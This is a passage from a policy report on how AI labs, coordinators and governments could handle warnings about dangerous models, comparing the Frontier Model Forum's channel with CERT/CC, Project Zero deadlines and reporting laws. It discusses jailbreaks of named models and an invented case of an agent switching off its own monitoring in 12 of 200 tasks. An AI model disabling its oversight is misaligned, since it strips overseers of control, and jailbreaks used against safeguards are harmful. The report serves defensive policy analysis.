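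The FMF has not, however, published an example in which one member told another that its product was dangerous. In the examples it has published, which predate the agreement, it arranged briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people misusing its models, and notified researchers at the other companies. In both cases a company was passing on its own findings, which it had already decided to make public. Collections of jailbreaks are useful to every member, and a company can share them without accusing anyone.

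Amazon and Anthropic are both members, so the Fable 5 warning could have been that example, but Herrera and Nolan don't mention the FMF in their account. Amazon had little need for an intermediary, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and presumably had contacts there. The channel would be more useful to two members with no such relationship. Members may already have used it to share such warnings in confidence.

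Who would see the message also matters. At the June hearing, Meserole called the FMF's mechanism multilateral, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Telling all five other members makes sense for a jailbreak that probably works on everybody's models. But if the fault is in one company's model, a message to the whole group would reveal it to four of the maker's other competitors, possibly before the maker had a fix. The FMF doesn't say publicly whether a member can write to just one other member.

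The larger gaps concern what happens after the message arrives. The public documents set no deadline for a reply and no duty to investigate, fix the problem or tell the sender what was done. They also don't specify what a sender may do if the receiving lab ignores the warning or disputes its severity. Even the permitted use called "incident response" is about preparing plans in advance, although a company dealing with a live problem could probably rely on the permission to fix its own systems. In discussing formal incident reporting, the FMF points out that a mechanism for receiving reports is different from the capacity to act on them, a distinction that also applies to its own channel.

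The FMF has since begun to fill one of these gaps. In November 2026 it proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale's criteria are close to those in a draft that Anthropic had worked on that summer with partners in Glasswing, its programme that gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they could secure their software. The scale also resembles CVSS, which software companies use to rate the severity of security flaws. A common scale could shorten arguments like the one Amazon's finding started. But this one covers only jailbreaks, and a high score does not by itself oblige a company to act by a certain date.

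### Sharing about distillation

The channel's most visible use so far has been against distillation by companies outside it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it has many legitimate uses. But Meserole told Congress that large-scale distillation that breaches a developer's terms is a security risk, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack.

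Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect such copying. Copying fits the agreement's category of threats fairly well. It is also a suitable subject for a closed group of rivals, because all three lose when somebody copies their models and none has to admit that its own model is dangerous. Meserole explained at the hearing that the evidence needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies.

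The members seem to have at most helped each other detect distillation, which is less than "unite to combat" suggests. At the June hearing, two months after the Bloomberg report, Representative Vince Fong asked what the United States should do to keep the world from depending on Chinese models. Meserole replied that foreign models used to match leading American ones after 12 to 18 months and now did so after about four to six, partly, he thought, because of distillation. But he said antitrust concerns had made the FMF "fairly conservative" about even discussing how to identify distillation. According to Hendrix's transcript, he added that the members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

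In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He has an interest in the answer, because the FMF is registered as a business association for US tax purposes and its members would benefit from more legal room to cooperate, although it has a policy against lobbying. Still, the caution he described seems to have limited what members did on a subject where they all wanted the same thing. A lab's lawyers might be at least as nervous about a message urging a competitor to withdraw a product. But telling a company about a fault in its own model may carry less legal risk than deciding together how to treat a common opponent, and Meserole's remarks don't settle the question.

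### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that too many companies are outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Start-ups and Chinese labs are also outside. According to its *Membership* page, the FMF looks for companies with a clear ability to develop and deploy frontier systems at scale, a proven commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute. A small company will usually fail the first requirement even if its product is dangerous.

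FAR.AI's tests show why membership matters and why it is not enough. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared what it would cost an attacker to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A channel without SpaceXAI can't help to fix Grok, but Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then and its model was also weak. Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI drew up a minimum standard for safeguards, using only defences that other developers already used. If that is right, the weaker companies' problem was partly that they had not adopted known defences, and more sharing alone would not have solved it.

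The FMF answers the complaint about outsiders by saying that it started small on purpose and intends to grow. In February 2026 it announced plans to test voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May it described the exchange among its six members as a first step and said it was working to bring in others. No non-member is publicly known to have joined since. Growth will also complicate the FMF's own argument, because each newcomer extends the channel's reach but makes it a little less like a small group of people who know each other. Chinese labs would be the hardest to bring in, because they would have to join a channel known mainly for catching Chinese companies that copy its members' models. The members also want clearer export-control rules before they share more even among themselves.

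Within a week of OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack, more than 30 companies had joined a security alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the FMF's founders, were not among them. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were planning a new standards body without government oversight, to open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A standards body need not compete with a channel for warnings. But if the industry ends up with several groups, a company with an urgent finding about another company's model will first have to work out which group the model's developer belongs to.

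Critics can also object that outsiders can't check the results. The FMF says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no number of exchanges and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. It could argue that publishing details, such as a working jailbreak, would help attackers. But attackers would learn almost nothing from totals, such as how many warnings members had sent about each other's models, how long a reply typically took and how many warnings led to a fix. In May the FMF said it aimed to publish more updates and lessons over the coming months, and including these figures would make its claims much easier to believe.

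A more serious worry is that members may protect one another. Each will eventually receive a warning, so all of them have an interest in keeping warnings quiet and letting the maker choose when to fix things. This would require no agreement, only that each company treat the others as it hopes to be treated. One reply is that these companies compete fiercely, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the jailbreak even though Amazon had billions of dollars riding on Anthropic's success. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", which suggests they had not expected such candour. But Jassy's call is a weak defence of the private channel, because he exerted pressure by going outside private communication. Amazon had also made the finding itself, so limits on what recipients may do with shared information would not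 obviously have applied to it. If members do start to protect one another, the main check on them is that a finder can still take its own evidence elsewhere.

For Lab A and Lab B, much depends on whether both are members. If they are, Lab A has somewhere to send its logs on Friday evening, and the people who read them should understand why it matters that an agent switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 200 tasks. Lab A would have to fit the finding into a category that doesn't quite describe it. It might also have to show the finding to Labs C and D, which would at least prompt them to check their own agents. Lab B could use the logs to repair its model and could expect the others not to exploit them commercially. But the published terms don't require Lab B to answer before Monday, or to restrict the agent while the two labs argue about the 6% rate. If Lab B doesn't answer, Lab A can write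 again, go to the government as Amazon's chief executive did, or give up. If Lab B is not a member, Lab A is back to looking for a personal contact.

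## The case for an independent coordinator with disclosure deadlines

Software companies used to ignore warnings too, so security researchers began setting deadlines. They tell the company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed number of days, whether or not a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who doesn't want to approach the company alone can go to a neutral coordinator, which contacts the company and sets the publication date. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want AI labs to adopt it because a lab can ignore a private warning more easily than one that will be made public in 45 days.

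### How the CERT Coordination Center handles a report

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread across the early internet and slowed thousands of computers to a halt. Experts at several universities worked out how to stop it but had trouble reaching everyone who needed the answer. A month later DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) wrote that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, and called a "network of key points of contact" an important part of the team's work. Hugging Face had no such network to turn to in July 2026.

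The centre, now known as CERT/CC, still takes in reports of software flaws. Its guide for finders, published by CERT/CC, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describe the following steps:

1. The finder submits a report, and CERT/CC's analysts try to verify it. They may decline a valid report if the flaw is minor or they are short of time.
2. CERT/CC contacts the maker. It passes on the finder's name unless the finder asks it not to.
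3. CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, or negotiates another date.
4. If the maker replies, CERT/CC helps it to develop and test a fix, and to warn "downstream" companies that have built the flawed component into their own products. If the maker stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself.
5. A week or two before publication, the maker and the finder see a draft and can comment on it.
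6. On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note. A silent maker gets one more reminder, and then the note appears anyway.

Anonymity would help a lab that reports on a rival, because the receiving lab would have to judge the evidence without knowing who stood to gain from it. CERT/CC also publicly posts the maker's statement, even when it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment. The finder gives up little, because it can still publish at any time, although CERT/CC decides when its own note appears.

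The 45-day rule took effect in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). One critic quoted at the time by Government Technology thought it too slow, and said waiting for the maker "just plays into the hands of the bad guys". Others think nobody should publish a flaw before a fix exists. CERT/CC answers that finders who see nothing happen often publish on their own, sometimes with working attack code, to force the maker to act. A deadline gives them a reason to wait. The same problem has appeared in AI, where people who find a jailbreak often post it on social media.

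The 45 days are only a default. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

### CVE numbers and the danger of a single funder

People who work on the same flaw at different companies need a common name for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw one number. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue, but a network of numbering authorities assigns the numbers, as CERT-EU's *CVE* explains. Many large software companies are authorities for their own products. CERT/CC prefers to let the maker assign the number, but will assign one itself if no affected maker is an authority, if a maker declines, or if several makers are involved and it is unclear which should act. So a maker can't keep a flaw out of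 the catalogue just by refusing to number it.

A maker who thinks a number is unjustified can dispute it, first with the authority that assigned it and then with bodies higher in the programme. If they can't settle whether the flaw is real, the record stays in the catalogue with the label "disputed". The programme rejects a number if, for example, it duplicates another or the supposed flaw turns out not to be one. The rejected number stays visible so that nobody reuses it. A catalogue of AI flaws could use a similar "disputed" label for cases like the Fable 5 jailbreak, whose severity Anthropic disputed.

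The CVE programme's weak point was its funding. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding for the programme would lapse the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. On 16 April, a group of long-time participants launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the programme more independent, Government Technology reported.

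CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who said the programme seemed to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes quoted in the same article, the programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". This makes another overnight scare less likely, but the programme still has the same main funder. In June 2026, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

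The CVE program does need to adapt, because AI is finding flaws so quickly. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

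The catalogue never stopped in 2025, but for a day companies around the world had reason to worry because it depended on one agency's decision about one contract. CERT/CC is similarly exposed because it belongs to a research centre that the US government funds. An AI coordinator paid for by the labs would instead have to publish embarrassing notices about its own funders. A mix of government, lab and foundation funding looks safer than either arrangement, though it would take longer to set up.

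### Google's Project Zero and its competitors

Unlike CERT/CC, which is neutral, Project Zero is a team of Google employees. The team looks for flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google's competitors, and sets its own disclosure deadlines. It is the closest precedent for one AI lab reporting a danger in another's model.

Google's researchers left the timing to the makers for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, since updated). Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. These delays matter because attackers often find the same flaws. Project Zero therefore gives every maker 90 days to fix a flaw.

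In October 2014 Google privately told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let someone with limited rights on a computer gain more control over it. Microsoft planned to release a fix on Tuesday, 13 January 2015, and asked Google to wait until then. *When Google Squares Off With Microsoft on Bug Disclosure, Only Users Lose* recounts that Google published the flaw when its 90-day deadline expired on Sunday, two days before the planned fix. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, the company's security response chief, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

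Betz had a serious argument as well as a grievance. He wrote that when finders report flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of them before a fix exists, and that the record is far worse for flaws made public before a fix. Most customers can't protect themselves until the maker releases an update. Fixes also differ in difficulty, so one time limit won't suit them all. He also didn't think it right for Microsoft's researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date, and then publish information that attackers could use.

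His comparison of exploitation rates is weaker than it sounds because nobody can count unnoticed attacks. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) also questioned Microsoft's motives, complaining that Microsoft had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when it dominated the field, and was objecting now that Google had done the same. But the two companies disagreed less than the argument suggested. A note under Betz's post acknowledged that Microsoft's policy also let it publish before a fix if a maker failed to respond. Both companies thus accepted publication when a maker ignored a warning, but they disagreed about a maker that had responded and would be two days late with its fix.

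A month later Google (2015) changed the policy in ways that would have prevented the quarrel. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or US public holiday would move to the next working day, and a maker that had scheduled a fix within 14 days after the deadline would get a grace period. Google also promised to hold its own products, such as Chrome and Android, to the same deadlines.

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 flaws subject to the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a fix. It says makers fixed 95.5% in time, or 96.9% since the two-week grace period began in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since that date, makers fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. That leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which makers fixed 169 (83%) in time. The share fixed within 90 days has therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement comes from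 the extra two weeks. This suggests that many makers work to whatever deadline they have and just miss it.

The figures also can't show how many flaws makers would have fixed without a deadline. Project Zero points out that one maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it chose these examples itself. It also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of reports that have no deadline, so some of its gains may have delayed fixes for flaws that other people reported. Even so, fixes that once took over six months, or never came, now nearly always arrive within 104 days. That change is large enough that deadlines probably caused a good part of it.

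The current rules, set out in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, give users 30 days to install a fix before the details come out. They work like this:

| What the maker does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
| --- | --- |
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Gets a grace period and releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix and no grace period | Day 90 |
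| Fixes a flaw that attackers are already using within 7 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Fixes such a flaw within a 3-day grace period | Day 37 |
| Has no fix for such a flaw and no grace period | Day 7 |

A maker can't keep a report secret by denying that there is a problem. If it says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the maker's answer. Project Zero says that makers now examine its reports more carefully as a result, and that it rarely disagrees with them about severity.

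In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The notice contains no technical details. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explained that the maker of a component often has a fix that companies using the component don't know they need. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had "mixed feelings" about the change, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

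Willis hoped that the mere existence of a software flaw no longer surprised or alarmed anyone. AI hasn't reached that point, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 over one jailbreak showed. An early notice about a newly launched model could drive customers away from its maker before anyone has checked the finding.

Companies put up with Project Zero partly because it is predictable. It has made only 10 exceptions in about 2,100 cases. Google's product teams normally get no early access to its reports about other companies' software, and its researchers often help to write the fix. A lab that sends one warning a year has no such record, so a deadline it set for a rival would look like an attack on the rival's launch. If the lab went through a coordinator, it could use rules that already applied to everyone.

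### Meltdown and Spectre, an embargo among rivals

One of Project Zero's 10 exceptions was for Meltdown and Spectre, two related sets of flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will need next and does some of the work in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to read secrets such as passwords, and on a rented cloud server the secrets might belong to another customer. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected nearly every modern processor.

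Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other research groups found them independently, which supports Project Zero's view that a secret flaw may not stay secret for long. The chipmakers couldn't protect users alone, so they needed help from Microsoft, Apple, the developers of Linux, and the largest cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. Many of these companies compete with each other, but they kept the secret for about seven months. Publication came 216 days after the first report, well over twice the usual 90 days.

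Many others first heard the news from the press. Smaller cloud companies had servers with the same flaws as Amazon's but no time to prepare. The group also left out the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, as well as the US government and CERT/CC, the organisation that coordinates such cases. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't alerted the government because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. CERT/CC's first public note advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this to installing updates. An early briefing would probably have prevented the mistake.

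The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers work in public. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing through a large change to the core of the system with little explanation, and in late December an AMD engineer's message to the developers hinted at the cause. The British technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January. The companies published the next day, six days early and before all the fixes were ready.

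Rivals can evidently keep an embargo for months when all of them are exposed. They did worse at deciding who else should know, and there was no neutral party to argue for including the smaller firms. Project Zero now declines by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen embargoes cause leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Its objection is reasonable for a flaw in one company's product, but less helpful when the fix needs twenty companies, because somebody then has to decide which ones to tell. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at least avoided one of the mistakes of 2018 by telling the US government about their cryptographic findings first.

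### Proposals to bring the system to AI

Researchers have been adapting these ideas to AI for several years. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that people report harmful AI behaviour ad hoc and that machine-learning flaws need their own disclosure process, in addition to the one for security holes. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the paper offered a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal wording developers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, and designs for "flaw bounties" that pay finders. The paper also called for a central body to pass each report to everyone affected.

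The paper and a working tool, FLARE-AI, both grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. Longpre and others released the tool in July 2026. It lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and choose who receives the report. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which even a finder may not legally possess. Six answers on the form are compulsory. Without the tool, a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

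FLARE-AI is not itself a coordinator. It keeps no central store of reports, which protects against theft but also means that nobody there chases a lab that doesn't answer. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. However, one of its pathways leads to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and the university's AI security incident team will review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. A report they accept would presumably fall under the 45-day rule, so AI already has the beginnings of a neutral coordinator with a deadline, though one that has not yet shown in public that it can handle a warning about a frontier model's behaviour.

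An independent coordinator could fill a large gap, since AI developers rarely pass reports on to each other. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but only two, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. Without that information, a recipient can't tell which reports are time-sensitive.

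Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a more powerful body, a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take in reports all year round, grade them on one public scale, and notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The labs would get a limited embargo to fix the problem. Afterwards the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay them a lab-funded bounty, and release figures on how long each lab took to fix its models. Critics complain that the Frontier Model Forum's reporting lacks this information. Taking the labs' money would create the conflict of interest described above, unless somebody else paid for the clearinghouse's staff.

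Another proposal, drafted in August 2026 by members of the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance, relies on learning instead of pressure. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and notify the organisations affected. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to the voluntary reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. Companies may be more open with a body that promises not to blame them, but an exchange that avoids blame and enforcement will struggle to change the behaviour of a lab that disagrees with its warning.

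### Where the analogy with software breaks down

A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code. The finder sends the maker a demonstration, which stops working once the flaw is fixed. Model behaviour is statistical, so a failed demonstration proves little and a successful fix is hard to recognise. Suppose Lab B says its agent now switches off its monitoring in fewer than 1% of tasks. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would need to see about 300 tasks in a row in which the agent left the monitoring on, because an agent with a 1% rate would produce such a run only about one time in 20 (0.99 to the power of 300). CERT/CC's list of disclosure problems includes the difficulty of attaching tools that observe what happens inside a system. Outsiders testing a closed model face this difficulty, since they can usually see only its outputs.

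A coordinator could handle this by agreeing on the test at the start. The report would include the tasks, the number of runs and the rate at which the problem counts as fixed. The coordinator would then rerun the test on new, similar tasks, so the maker couldn't pass just by training on the original ones. This would take more work than running a software demonstration, but labs already measure their models this way.

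Agreeing on what counts as a flaw is harder for AI models than for ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues define flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and they admit that deciding what to report involves choices about acceptable AI behaviour. Software makers rarely defend a security hole, but a lab might well defend a model that complies with a borderline request. Project Zero's rule for makers who won't fix a flaw would make many of these disagreements public immediately, and if there were a lot of them, readers would stop paying attention. A coordinator also has to deal with false or abusive reports, which a rival has more motive than most to send.

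When one flaw affects models from many labs, telling only one lab leaves the others' users exposed, but telling them all makes a leak more likely. The clearinghouse's plan to notify every affected lab at once is fairer than what happened with Meltdown and Spectre, because a small developer would hear at the same time as Google. Existing contracts can obstruct this, as with bounty programmes that forbid participants to tell anyone else. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks is better because it requires no confidentiality agreement, lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and explicitly allows them to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

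AI labs have two advantages here over the Linux developers. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter without showing anyone the code, so the fix reveals less about the flaw. The fix also reaches every user at once, without their having to install anything. Project Zero, by contrast, needs its 30-day waiting period because people take time to update their phones and computers.

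The lab can't always produce a proper fix. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The case of Fable 5 supports their argument, since Anthropic got the model back online with a single filter. Misaligned behaviour can be harder to fix because it comes from training, and more training might reduce the behaviour in tests without removing it elsewhere, or might make something else worse.

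A deadline can still be useful if it requires the maker to reduce the danger rather than fix the model. If a lab's agent turns off its monitoring, the lab could, within days, keep the logs on a machine the agent can't reach or withdraw some of the agent's permissions. It could then spend months retraining the model. Software security already handles hard cases this way, and CERT/CC allows longer deadlines for changes to standards for the same reason.

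Neither kind of repair works for a model whose weights are public, because the maker can't recall the copies. A published technique for defeating the model's safeguards will keep working as long as those copies exist. FLARE-AI can send reports to the platforms that host models, which could stop offering the file or attach a warning, but the maker itself can do much less before a deadline. The coordinator would be more useful here if it warned defenders privately. It might withhold the technique permanently and publish only the fact that the safeguards have failed.

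The most important difference is that publishing a jailbreak can help attackers much more than publishing a software flaw. Project Zero argues that disclosing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because a usable attack usually needs several flaws and a lot of skilled work, and people with that skill could find flaws of their own. But a jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window, so Project Zero's argument doesn't apply to the most dangerous jailbreaks. It would be indefensible for a coordinator to publish instructions for getting weapons advice from a popular model just because the maker missed the deadline by a day.

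Supporters of disclosure for AI mostly accept that some details should stay private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and would let finders describe their work only in general terms, after a fix or once a reasonable period has passed. Software security offers good precedents. CERT/CC said in 2000 that it would keep withholding working attack code, and Project Zero names only the product and the dates in its early notices.

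The coordinator would then threaten that, when the deadline passes, it will publish a sentence such as "Lab B has known for 45 days about a serious jailbreak and has not fixed it." This wouldn't tell attackers how the jailbreak works, but it would tell them where to look, and AI tools may help them find it quickly. It would still put pressure on Lab B, because customers and officials would read it, and after what happened to Fable 5 no lab can assume that officials will do nothing. A vague notice may even create too much pressure, since readers can't judge how serious the flaw is and may imagine the worst. The coordinator would therefore need to check the finding itself before publishing anything, and print the lab's reply beside the notice.

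The usual disclosure periods also look too long. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it and Anthropic published their 2025 tests of each other's older models, so a 90-day deadline could expire after most people have stopped using the model concerned. AI also helps attackers find flaws and write attacks faster. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, argues that this speed can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. That is a fair point about software that thousands of companies must test before they install an update, but a lab that controls its own servers has less reason to delay. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack seems a better standard for a serious danger in a hosted system, with more time to fix the underlying training.

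In the invented case, Lab A could send its logs to CERT/CC on Friday evening, ask it to withhold Lab A's name, and list Labs C and D as companies that might have the same problem. If CERT/CC took the case, it would try to reproduce the 12 shutdowns in 200 tasks and would contact Lab B. Even if Lab B didn't answer, CERT/CC would by default publish a note after 45 days. The note wouldn't need to describe a technique, because the agent shut off its monitoring without any trick from a user. But there is no guarantee that anyone at CERT/CC or Lab B would read the logs before Monday, and CERT/CC might decline the report because an unprompted shutdown isn't the kind of flaw it usually handles. Lab A would do better to also write to Lab B directly at the same time and tell it that the 45-day period has started.

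## The case for a government hub and a legal duty to report

CERT/CC can embarrass a lab that ignores a warning, but it can't make the lab restrict a model, as a government can. In the third design, a public authority receives warnings about dangerous models, and the law requires labs to report certain dangers to it. Lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have passed or proposed such duties, though these mostly cover a company's own models.

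### Powers that a rival doesn't have

Amazon could only tell Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak, whereas the US government got the model taken offline. But it did so using export controls, which exist for other purposes. Officials will probably intervene again when a danger looks serious enough. That is a good argument for a law that defines when they may do so, on what evidence and for how long.

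Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order, and it could seek a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

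This is far more orderly than the 90-minute ultimatum over Fable 5, but it applies only to catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Most warnings between labs won't meet that threshold. The European Commission has a less restricted power under the EU's AI Act, and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

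A law also reaches labs that would never join a voluntary group. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer in U.S. commerce that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which presumably includes SpaceXAI. But as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models below that threshold, and the bill lets the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it.

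The bill's registration requirement might help as much as its emergency power. Every large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and name three contacts, including one responsible for answering official inquiries. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials could have used such a list to ask every lab to check its logs. The public register would omit the contact details, so a rival lab would still have to go through the government to reach those contacts.

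A hub that gets reports from every lab can also notice what their problems have in common. For example, a mistake by one contractor, Irregular, led to the break-ins by both Anthropic's and Meta's models.

### Who must report what, and how fast

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident involving one of its own models, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice turns that into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending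 on the harm.

The FRONTIER Act would set a nationwide 72-hour deadline, but it is not yet law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Status, December 2026 | Danger in another company's model |
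| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in the 24-hour cases | In force | May report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | State of New York | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | No duty |
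| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious security breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | May report |
| FRONTIER Act | As in California, but stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce Department, or police in the 24-hour cases | Not passed | May report |
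| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour by its models, even if the significance is uncertain | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | Announced in September 2026 | Not covered |

Congress is also considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* says the bill would cover dangerous capabilities as well as incidents and security breaches, so a developer might have to report before anything had gone wrong. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, the federal standards agency.

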